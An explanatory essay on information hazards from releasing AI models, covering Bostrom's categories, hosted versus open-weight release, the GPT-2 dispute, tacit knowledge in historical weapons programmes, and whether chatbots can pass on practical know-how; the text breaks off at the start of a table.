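# Information hazards from releasing interactive AI models, and what developers can contain

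## Information hazards and the ways an AI model is released

*Information Hazards*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A secret blueprint in an unlocked drawer is therefore already a hazard. The paper's examples range from bomb designs to football results that spoil a match for a fan who has yet to watch it. The idea applies to AI because companies now release models that answer questions on almost any subject, and some true answers could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. A developer has to decide who may question such a model and whether anyone may download a copy.

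Bostrom deliberately excluded false information from his definition of information hazards. Many of the harms of false information are obvious, such as the harm to people who believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe. True information is harder to deal with because most people presume in favour of spreading it. He points out that even a creationist who wants evolution out of the schools objects to it as an error and would happily see the truth taught in its place. The restriction also matters in practice, because correction, the usual remedy for a falsehood, cannot be used against an accurate weapon design.

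Calling information hazardous does not settle whether anyone should suppress it. Bostrom thought that the best response would often be to do nothing, because ignorance has its own dangers and secrecy rules have often benefited the insiders who keep the secrets.

### Details, ideas, attention and templates

Bostrom classified information hazards by the harm they do and by how the information travels. The second classification is more useful for AI models, and four of its six categories matter for them.

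A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. More ordinary data can also be hazardous, as in his example of a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home.

An idea hazard is an idea that is dangerous even without details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, because the team can work out the rest. A demonstration helps even more, because once one country has exploded a bomb, every other country knows that a bomb can be built.

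An attention hazard can arise from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search through a huge number of possible methods, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search, including a defender who publicly discusses worries about a country's weak points. Clumsy attempts to suppress information also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer, was rather dull by Bostrom's account, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

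A template hazard works through example. A firm may copy how a rival organises its work even though nobody at the rival wrote the method down. Such information is close to tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by practice or from experts and find hard to put into writing.

Reducing one of these hazards can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Removing dangerous details from a model's answers reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard. If a developer announces that it is withholding a model because the model is so good at finding software flaws, its rivals learn that such a model is possible.

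### Falsehoods, private data and machines that act

The definition excludes misinformation. A chatbot that invents a drug dosage may kill someone, but the remedy is to make it more accurate, which would make an information hazard worse.

Privacy leaks are harder to classify. A model that discloses a stranger's real address has spread true information, so the leak fits Bostrom's definition. But it endangers the person who lives there, whereas knowledge of how to make a weapon endangers people at large. Developers can try to remove personal records before training, but they cannot simply remove much of the knowledge about weapons, because it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends.

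An AI agent, a model that takes actions as well as writing answers, can do harm without giving anyone information. Bostrom classed such cases separately, as robot hazards, where the danger comes from a machine's physical powers, and artificial intelligence hazards, where it comes from the program's intelligence. An agent that enters a network may have the same underlying ability as a model that explains to a user how to enter it, but the agent does not need a human to understand the instructions and carry them out.

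Bostrom's list has no entry for a machine that answers questions. The closest is what he called an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system serves a harmful purpose while working as its designers intended. He had in mind government databases and the personal data that firms such as Google collect.

Ten years later, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) applied the concept to language models, the programs trained to predict text that underlie today's chatbots, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The team, mostly from the AI laboratory DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area was information hazards, which they introduced with Bostrom's definition and which mainly covered private and sensitive data. They cited one real case, in which a chatbot called Lee Luda gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. They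 also anticipated that a model might correctly guess a user's religion from their writing, or piece together a military secret from many documents.

Weidinger and colleagues put help with cyberattacks and weapons under a different heading, malicious uses, and again marked the risk as only anticipated. Even for weapons they had computer code in mind, and their example was software for autonomous weapon systems. This was reasonable in the summer of 2021, when a person still had to correct a language model's code, and the team had deliberately excluded abilities that were several years away. Researchers can decide case by case whether to publish a dangerous result, but the team doubted that anyone could exercise such control over what leaks out of a language model, and that doubt has held up.

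Since then, concern has moved to the matters they left to malicious users. In biology and chemistry it has returned to weapons, which were among Bostrom's first examples. In computing it has begun to determine who gets a model at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the US government had approved. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after the Commerce Department had in effect banned the model. Officials feared that hackers would use its ability to find software flaws to attack critical networks.

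A later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, also went only to vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that OpenAI credits the model with finding 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. By its own count, OpenAI also used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. If those Linux figures are accurate, the nature of the hazard has changed since 2021, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found.

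### What leaves the developer's hands

A developer can release a model's outputs or its weights. Outputs are the answers the model produces. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls. Users reach it through a website or a programming interface, which lets other software send it requests, and they receive only its outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

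*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, released in stages, hosted, open to other software through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which adds the training data and the code. Separately, developers choose whether to admit the public or only selected users. Four arrangements matter most for dangerous knowledge.

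| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | A description and chosen samples | Keep every outsider from using the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Hosted model, open to the public | Outputs | Monitor requests, limit their number, change the safeguards, shut out a user | ChatGPT |
| Hosted model, vetted users | Outputs | All of that, and choose who may ask | GPT-6 Cyber |
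| Open weights | The model itself | Very little once people have copies | Meta's Llama 3.1 |

Safeguards, in the table, are any measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, whether inside the model or around it.

Limits on how a model is released don't fully contain it. Even a paper gives away some information, and Solaiman counts a technical account of the training among the things that help others rebuild a model. Vetting users works tolerably for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw access, but badly for a downloadable one, because an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. A model's outputs can also transfer its abilities to other models. In distillation, a developer trains one model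 on the outputs of another, and according to NDTV, OpenAI sees groups trying to do this with its models.

Permission to download a model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on money and hardware, on technical ease of use, and on whether the model does what the user needs. According to its figures from early 2025, running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. At about $25,000 each, the processors cost $200,000 in total, before the cost of servers. The processors for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost about $256,000. Small distilled versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, ran on a personal computer.

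Such prices deter amateurs more than funded groups, but not by much, since anyone can rent processors by the hour or pay by the word to use an open-weight model that another company hosts. Ease of use may matter more. A well-designed chat window lets people without technical training do technical work, and Solaiman and colleagues note that this includes people with bad intentions; early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard had already produced malicious code for users. A model hosted by its developer may well reach more untrained people than an open one that needs a rack of processors, but the developer can monitor how people use it, while people can run an open model without anyone monitoring them. Experiments are needed to measure the marginal risk of either kind of model, meaning how much it adds to what a search engine already offers.

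### The quarrel over GPT-2

The first public dispute over withholding a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The model had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and had learned to predict the next word from the text of 8 million web pages, though it sometimes wrote about impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. These are all ways of deceiving people, so GPT-2 was hardly an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

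The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized the decision the same month. It argued that OpenAI had listed dangers instead of seriously assessing them, and had let journalists try the full model but not academics. Even worse, in the EFF's view, a respected laboratory was endangering the custom of open publication in a field where a few rich companies already held most of the computing power. The group also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means keeping a flaw from the public until the product's maker has fixed it. With GPT-2, there was no maker to warn and no fix to wait for, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

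Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued against release in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He conceded that a copy would probably be online within a few months, and that the governments and large companies with most to gain from the model could build their own. But he thought that withholding it gave lawmakers some time to respond, and that researchers should practise such decisions on a model whose release would do limited damage.

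OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had published a model of the full size. On the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and admitted that it could not know of every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the model was harmless, or that it was dangerous but OpenAI had held it back in time, since the public had only the smaller versions to misuse for nine months.

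That argument matters more for models whose answers are true and useful, and how a developer should release one now depends on three questions. The first is whether a person can do more harm with a model that replies to follow-up questions than with the same facts in print. The second is whether it matters that copies of the weights sit on machines the developer does not control. The third is how much the developer can contain by limiting which outputs reach whom, or by withholding a model or a finding.

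## What published text passes on and what it leaves out

Whether a model makes people more dangerous depends on what they could already do with books and papers. Anyone can copy a printed text, and its author cannot recall the copies. But the text is fixed, so it cannot correct a reader's mistakes. Plato complained in the *Phaedrus* that someone who questions a piece of writing only gets the same words again. Someone who misreads a step in a laboratory protocol learns of the mistake when the experiment fails, and the failure rarely shows which step they misread.

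Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, ranks what researchers can release about a piece of software, from the bare idea through a detailed paper to the trained model, the source code and a finished product. Releases further along this scale require less expertise from the recipient. Software can be published as a finished product because code is text that a computer can run, but someone still has to do the work described in a physics or biology paper by hand, however detailed the paper is.

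### Knowledge that stays with people

The chemist Michael Polanyi called the knowledge that text leaves out "tacit knowledge", and remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, his motive was partly political. Polanyi had emigrated to Britain, where some scientists wanted the state to plan research, and he argued that a scientist's knowledge is too personal for any state to possess. Sociologists later took up the idea without the politics. Their usual example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but hardly any can explain.

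Harry Collins, a British sociologist, studied attempts by several British laboratories to copy a carbon dioxide laser that ran at ordinary air pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. He interviewed the people who tried to build it and published the results in 1974 as *The TEA Set*, after the laser's abbreviated name. They were professional physicists with suitable equipment, and the design was in print, but nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who got a laser working had been in contact with somebody who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who understood the device but had never built one did not help.

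They lacked some knowledge that the first builders had without realising it. The length of certain electrical leads turned out to be critical, but for some time no one knew this, so no one could have written it down. Other gaps arose because some of the laboratories were rivals, and their scientists answered questions truthfully but didn't volunteer the rest.

Writers on tacit knowledge tend not to separate what people haven't written down from what they can't. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), defines it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" made completely explicit. A fuller paper or a patient expert can supply the first kind, but learners have to acquire the second through practice. The laser study shows that papers left out something essential, but not how much of it a better paper could have included.

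The boundary between what published text passes on and what it leaves out also shifts over time. Dennis describes how early builders of cyclotrons, the first machines for accelerating particles in a spiral, often failed unless they had a student of the inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a firm can buy a particle accelerator. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and it now comes as a machine with a training course. Manufacturers have built the skill into the equipment, so an old paper may be easier to follow now than when it was published.

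### Weapons programmes that had the documents

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to the bomb. They argued that the physics preserved in textbooks was never enough to build one, contrary to the common assumption that it makes nuclear weapons impossible to uninvent. Building one also takes skills, which decay when people stop using them. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, a state with the old drawings would have to do something closer to reinventing the weapons than copying them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes this loss of skill among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

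The first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the technical staff numbered around 3,000, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had expected to be simple.

In the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than it took to invent. Britain also needed longer than the original project, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

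These cases are suggestive, but none of them isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. When the US government founded a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed, and one left the test tower standing. Dennis adds that the Livermore team was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so the effects of inexperience and ambition are hard to separate.

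Testimony from the designers is better evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, who insisted that even the best computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. But the designers had an interest in thinking themselves irreplaceable, and they were describing refined modern weapons. MacKenzie concedes that a crude device might need much less skill, that related civilian industries teach some of the same skills, and that just knowing the task is possible helps later attempts. He compares tacit knowledge to friction, and Dennis largely agrees that a programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop.

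Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing partly on interviews with former weapons scientists. The Soviet Union's new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received written protocols and experienced staff from older sites, but still took years to get the process working. She attributed the delay to organisation as much as biology, because secrecy kept skilled staff from teaching one another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and access to the open scientific literature, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have hurt anyone.

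But the Soviet plant eventually succeeded, and Aum's failures had several causes, including poor choices that better advice might have prevented. The cult also made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Documents alone have been a poor route to a biological weapon, but the cases are few, and the difficulty of making a weapon from documents has protected people less well against chemical attacks.

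### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked recent PhDs to design a nuclear bomb without secret information, which was close to a direct test of what open literature can teach (National Security Archive, 2025). France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about an "Nth country" that might come next. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were told to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" explosive force, enough to change a small nation's foreign relations if it built a few.

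None of the three had worked on weapons. Their doctorates were on subjects such as beta decay and liquid helium, and they had no training in several fields that bomb design requires. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the laboratory's own account, explains how it kept its secrets from them. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, in case a raised eyebrow gave something away. Laboratory staff ran calculations and experiments for them, based on open information, but never volunteered anything. James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the briefings, compared this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

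After about three person-years of effort, nearly half of it spent writing up the work, the team submitted a final design in December 1966. The laboratory staged a hypothetical test in April 1967. According to Dobson, Frank told the team afterwards that the bomb would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the public record supports such a claim. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points to the laboratory's official critique, of which censors left only a few sentences legible. According to those sentences, the laboratory's own detailed calculations disagreed with the team's figures, and confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein's hunch was that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. The 1969 report, released after he wrote, states flatly that the experiment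 succeeded, but the Department of Energy blacked out the results in that report too. Livermore's staff could compare the design with real weapons, so their verdict deserves more weight than an outsider's hunch. Outsiders can't tell whether "successful" meant that the bomb would have performed as its designers predicted or only that it would have gone off.

On either reading, the experiment counts against any claim that design knowledge would stay with those who already had it. Three people with no weapons experience used published sources to produce a design that professionals took seriously. Unlike the Los Alamos physicists, they knew that a bomb could work, and they could read two decades of open publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. But when a questioner asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter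 of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research.

It is also a less pure test of published text than people usually assume, because the team could send out questions and get calculations in reply, which no book provides. Dobson and Selden later said that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

The experiment did not test construction. From the start, the laboratory excluded producing nuclear material, which Frank called the first major technical problem, along with engineering and fabrication. According to an estimate in the project's files, a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. Wellerstein notes that drawing a bomb is trivial compared with making the material and assembling the device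 without killing oneself. Most of the hands-on skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about are used in construction, so the experiment is evidence against their thesis only where it concerns the designer's judgement.

### Two attempts to stop publication

American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 the government tried to enforce this against *The Progressive*, a radical magazine in Wisconsin that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a journalist with no security clearance who had worked out the principle from published sources and interviews.

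In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that a magazine article contained secret data and that publishing it would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction in March 1979. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might let a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He considered wrongly allowing publication worse than delaying a magazine.

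The injunction held for about half a year and defeated its own purpose. According to MacKenzie, the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's guesses. Spreading hydrogen bomb information became a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had placed it after declassifying it by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Chuck Hansen, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

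Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. As Hagendorff recounts, the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 had already raised fears of bioterrorism, and such cases had led to demands that editors reject or modify a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefit to society.

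In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The board feared that someone might copy the virus and cause a pandemic. Opponents answered that health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses needed those details. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to suspend this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

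Officials planned to withhold the details from the public and send the complete papers only to scientists and health agencies with a legitimate need. The plan failed largely because no one had a workable system for deciding who qualified or for stopping recipients from passing the papers on. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised manuscripts, in which Fouchier made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and it changed its advice. It voted unanimously in favour of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June.

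Both disputes ended with the full text in print, but Morland's secret was harder to keep. Any clever amateur with access to a library could find it, and other people did. The flu results came from two specialised laboratories, and the details were not widely available until the authorities agreed to release them. That experience suggests that officials can delay the spread of a finding when few people could reproduce it, and that the hard part is sharing it with only some readers.

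### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In both disputes, people argued about whether publication would enable more harm than it prevented. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what the answer depends on. Its framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a publication that scores badly may still be worth having.

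The framework's first factor on the attacker's side is what attackers would have learned anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common excuse that a rival team will soon publish the same result, since any researcher in the field could use it. They tell researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. The next factor is whether attackers could understand and apply the publication, which depends on their skill, their money, and how much the text leaves out. A paper helps attackers less when the task requires more tacit knowledge that they lack.

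These considerations imply that publication most helps actors of middling ability, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Weaker actors can't use the knowledge, and the strongest would have found it without help. Judge Warren's medium-sized nation fits this description well. The width of the zone depends on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very capable actors gain from reading about it. If a publication includes a ready-made tool, the zone extends down to people with almost no skill. The framework assumes that a reader's ability is fixed at the moment of publication, which is reasonable for a journal article but less so for anything that can teach the reader new skills.

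Publication helps defenders if they would not have found the knowledge themselves and can act on it. Their ability to act depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will work on one, and how easily it can spread to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. A remedy existed, but it meant replacing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. The locksmiths called him irresponsible, though his conduct would have been normal in computer security, the field he came from.

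Computer security is open about software flaws because disclosure tends to favour the defender, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks. It removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. An attacker may well know of the flaw already, since new flaws keep appearing and are easier to find than scientific discoveries.

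Shevlane and Dafoe objected that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking whether the same conditions applied to AI. One of two students who published their own version of GPT-2 complained that OpenAI's delay of several months was far longer than the usual month or so for software flaws. But as the EFF had pointed out, GPT-2 had no patch to wait for. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. That judgement is still disputed for open-weight models.

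The comparison with software is even less favourable for biology, because nobody can send a patch to a human immune system. Scientists have failed for decades to make a vaccine against HIV, and where a vaccine is possible, someone has to develop, test and manufacture it, then persuade people one by one to take it. Knowledge that helps an attacker may also be of little use in defence. Shevlane and Dafoe make this point about nuclear weapons, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. Some biological findings help defenders more than that, and Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the prospect of an effective treatment within a reasonable time could justify publication. In the H5N1 case, though, the main benefit on offer was earlier warning of a dangerous strain, and doctors would still have needed a vaccine.

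## What changes when the source can answer questions

A reader stuck halfway through a printed protocol can reread it or look for an expert. A reader with a language model can also describe the problem and get a reply specific to it. People disagree about whether this makes a model a different kind of hazard from a book, and part of the disagreement is about what a language model is.

### A tutor or a library

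In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the difference is large. His concern about biological weapons was "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He feared that a model could guide a person of average ability through a complex process and help fix whatever went wrong, much as technical support helps a customer with a broken computer, but possibly over weeks or months. He argued that few people now have both the skill to make such a weapon and the wish to use it, because the skill usually comes with a long education and a career to lose. A model that gave this help would provide the skill to people who already have the wish. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, it would extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people.

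Amodei believed the models of that time were probably close to being able, without safeguards, to help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. He predicted that later models could do the same for a person of average ability. He sells such models, so he benefits if people think they are powerful but loses out if they also seem dangerous.

The opposing view treats a model as a new way of reaching what other people have written. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group language models with print and internet search. In their example, a person who has a chatbot write a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Their coauthor Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, put it more bluntly in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025),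 arguing that fearing models will grow into uncontrollable minds makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

They were arguing about whether models are minds, and said little about weapons. In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar view to misuse in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* They had found very little evidence that open language models helped malicious people more than tools without AI did, and noted that the supposedly dangerous information in one study was also on Wikipedia. But they were judging the models of 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

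The two views conflict less than they seem to. Farrell and colleagues accept that models reorganise and transform the text they draw on, and a model built entirely from public text could still give useful answers about an experiment that failed this morning. When judging the hazard, what a model does for its user that a library doesn't matters more than what the model is.

### What a responsive source does for its user

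The simplest service a model provides is gathering scattered material. A search engine returns pages that match the user's words, and the user still has to open them, reconcile them and notice what is missing. A model can merge many sources into one answer, which *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) lists as one of several advantages over search.

Sceptics reply that search engines already find all of this, so a model only saves a determined reader some time. Amodei answers that search engines never did, because certain key steps and much practical know-how are not on the web. That answer is weaker than it looks, because a model learns largely from the same public text and has to infer any unwritten step from related work, which it may do wrongly. Saving time can also be dangerous, since a model that picks the few useful facts out of a mass of public ones creates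 what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

A model can also fit an explanation to the person who asked for it. A textbook writer has to imagine one kind of reader, while a model can rephrase a passage for someone who lacks the background. Sandbrink adds that a model can bring up a variable the user didn't know to ask about. This would have helped the young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment a lot, because they had to work out for themselves what to ask.

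A wrong explanation can be just as clear as a right one, which is a problem for novices. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes asking ChatGPT who he was. It gave a convincing answer that listed six books as his. Because he knows what he has written, Collins noticed that one had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books.

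Sandbrink expected in 2023 that such inventions would probably disappear as models improved. *More problems of large language models* (2026) still sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds, four of which concern how models interact with people. The classification doesn't show how often these failures happen, but Farrell and colleagues give a reason to expect more of them in unusual work, since models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

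A confident error matters more the later the user discovers it. When a program fails to run, the user learns at once that something is wrong and can ask again. A laboratory procedure may take days and use up materials before it fails.

Unlike a printed source, a model can suggest why a procedure failed. The user describes what happened, or uploads a photograph if the model accepts images, and gets back some likely causes. Sandbrink thinks such help might have made a difference to Aum Shinrikyo, whose chief biologist had the relevant protocols and still failed at an essential step, though this is a guess about one of the cult's several failures.

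Describing a fault takes skill, however. An experienced technician can see that a sample looks wrong, whereas a beginner may not notice or may photograph the wrong thing. Some faults aren't visible at all. Farrell and colleagues observe that people need background knowledge and ingenuity to get useful information out of models. Follow-up questions from the model help, but they don't fully replace direct inspection, just as a doctor who can question a patient by telephone still has good reasons to examine them.

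A model stays available for as long as a project lasts, while few human experts would answer a stranger's questions every day for months without wondering what the stranger was making. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), a paper about how workers acquire skill, describes solitary trial and error as a possible but inefficient substitute for a mentor. If a model can do part of a mentor's job, a person working alone might finish a long project much faster.

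A person guided by a model still needs persistence. Amodei includes this point in what he considers the best objection to his view, and grants that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a process that takes months. He replies that ideological terrorists often have it, and gives the September 11 hijackers as his example. The reply is fair, but it means that a model's guidance matters mainly to people who can already plan and wait, who are fewer than people with a grudge.

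An AI agent can take over some of the steps. Sandbrink foresaw agents that would divide a task into pieces, operate specialised software and direct laboratory robots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists agents and autonomous laboratories among recent advances in biological AI. Agents might also do the work of colleagues, leaving a secret programme with fewer people to coordinate and keep quiet.

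Biology and chemistry still require hands-on work from anyone without access to an automated laboratory. Breaking into a network may require none, so an agent can replace a skilled human more completely in a cyberattack than in making a physical weapon.

### Whether conversation can pass on tacit knowledge

If hands-on work is the main obstacle, much depends on whether a model can talk someone through it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins separated three kinds of tacit knowledge that he had run together in his earlier writing, including his study of the laser builders. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken for incidental reasons, such as secrecy or what he calls "mismatched saliences", where the person who has the knowledge doesn't realise that the other person needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes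 from living among people who share a practice. For instance, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks it cannot judge how imperfect the finished product can be and still be acceptable.

Collins later thought that much of the knowledge passed between the laser builders was relational: they had needed somebody to tell them things, and a forthcoming source could have done so piece by piece. This favours the tutor view. Sandbrink likewise expects AI assistants to help where a protocol omits small adjustments that people could put into words, or where a problem draws on several specialities. He expects them to be of little help with the muscle memory needed to handle a pipette.

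But a language model is much like the go-betweens in the laser study, who had never built the device and were no help. It was trained on many descriptions of building things but has no experience of building any. It can supply a missing detail only if the detail is in its training data or follows from something there.

A model may, however, be able to extract know-how from records of experts at work, even when the experts can't state it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths tutoring. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o real conversations in which a young pupil made a mistake, along with replies from novice and expert tutors, and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. They then asked people who had never tutored maths to reply to five pupils' mistakes, after showing some of them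 a set of guidance. After exclusions, 456 people remained in five groups. Guidance that the model had drawn from the conversations brought novices closer to the experts than guidance that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

So the experts' replies contained something the experts had not managed to explain. The result may not carry over to a laboratory. A tutor's reply is text, so the model could analyse the whole performance from the transcript, whereas a written record of laboratory work leaves out what people did with their hands. The scoring may also be biased because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and rated the replies, although experienced tutors rated 40 of the conversations as a check.

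Collins himself has argued that in some senses "language contains practice". He means that an outsider who spends long enough talking with a group can become indistinguishable from its members under questioning. This suggests that a model could acquire much expertise from text. But the go-betweens in the laser study could presumably have answered such questions well too.

Predictions about what machines will never do have a poor record. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Collins once argued that computers would never drive in traffic, since this takes social knowledge. Driverless taxis now do it. According to Lowney, Collins concedes that researchers could in principle make bodily skills explicit, because a machine can perform them. But a machine's ability to perform a skill does not teach that skill to people, and an explicit account may not either. A beginner who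 was given a full account of the physics of balance would still fall off the bicycle. Where only practice teaches a skill, a model can comment on the learner's attempts, which may make practice more efficient, or it can direct a machine that does the work instead.

### An eight-step project

The value of partial help depends on how the parts of a project combine. Suppose a hypothetical project, not modeled on any real task, has eight steps and fails if any one of them fails. Suppose also that the person gets one attempt at each step, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The chance of finishing is then the eight chances multiplied together.

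| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing |
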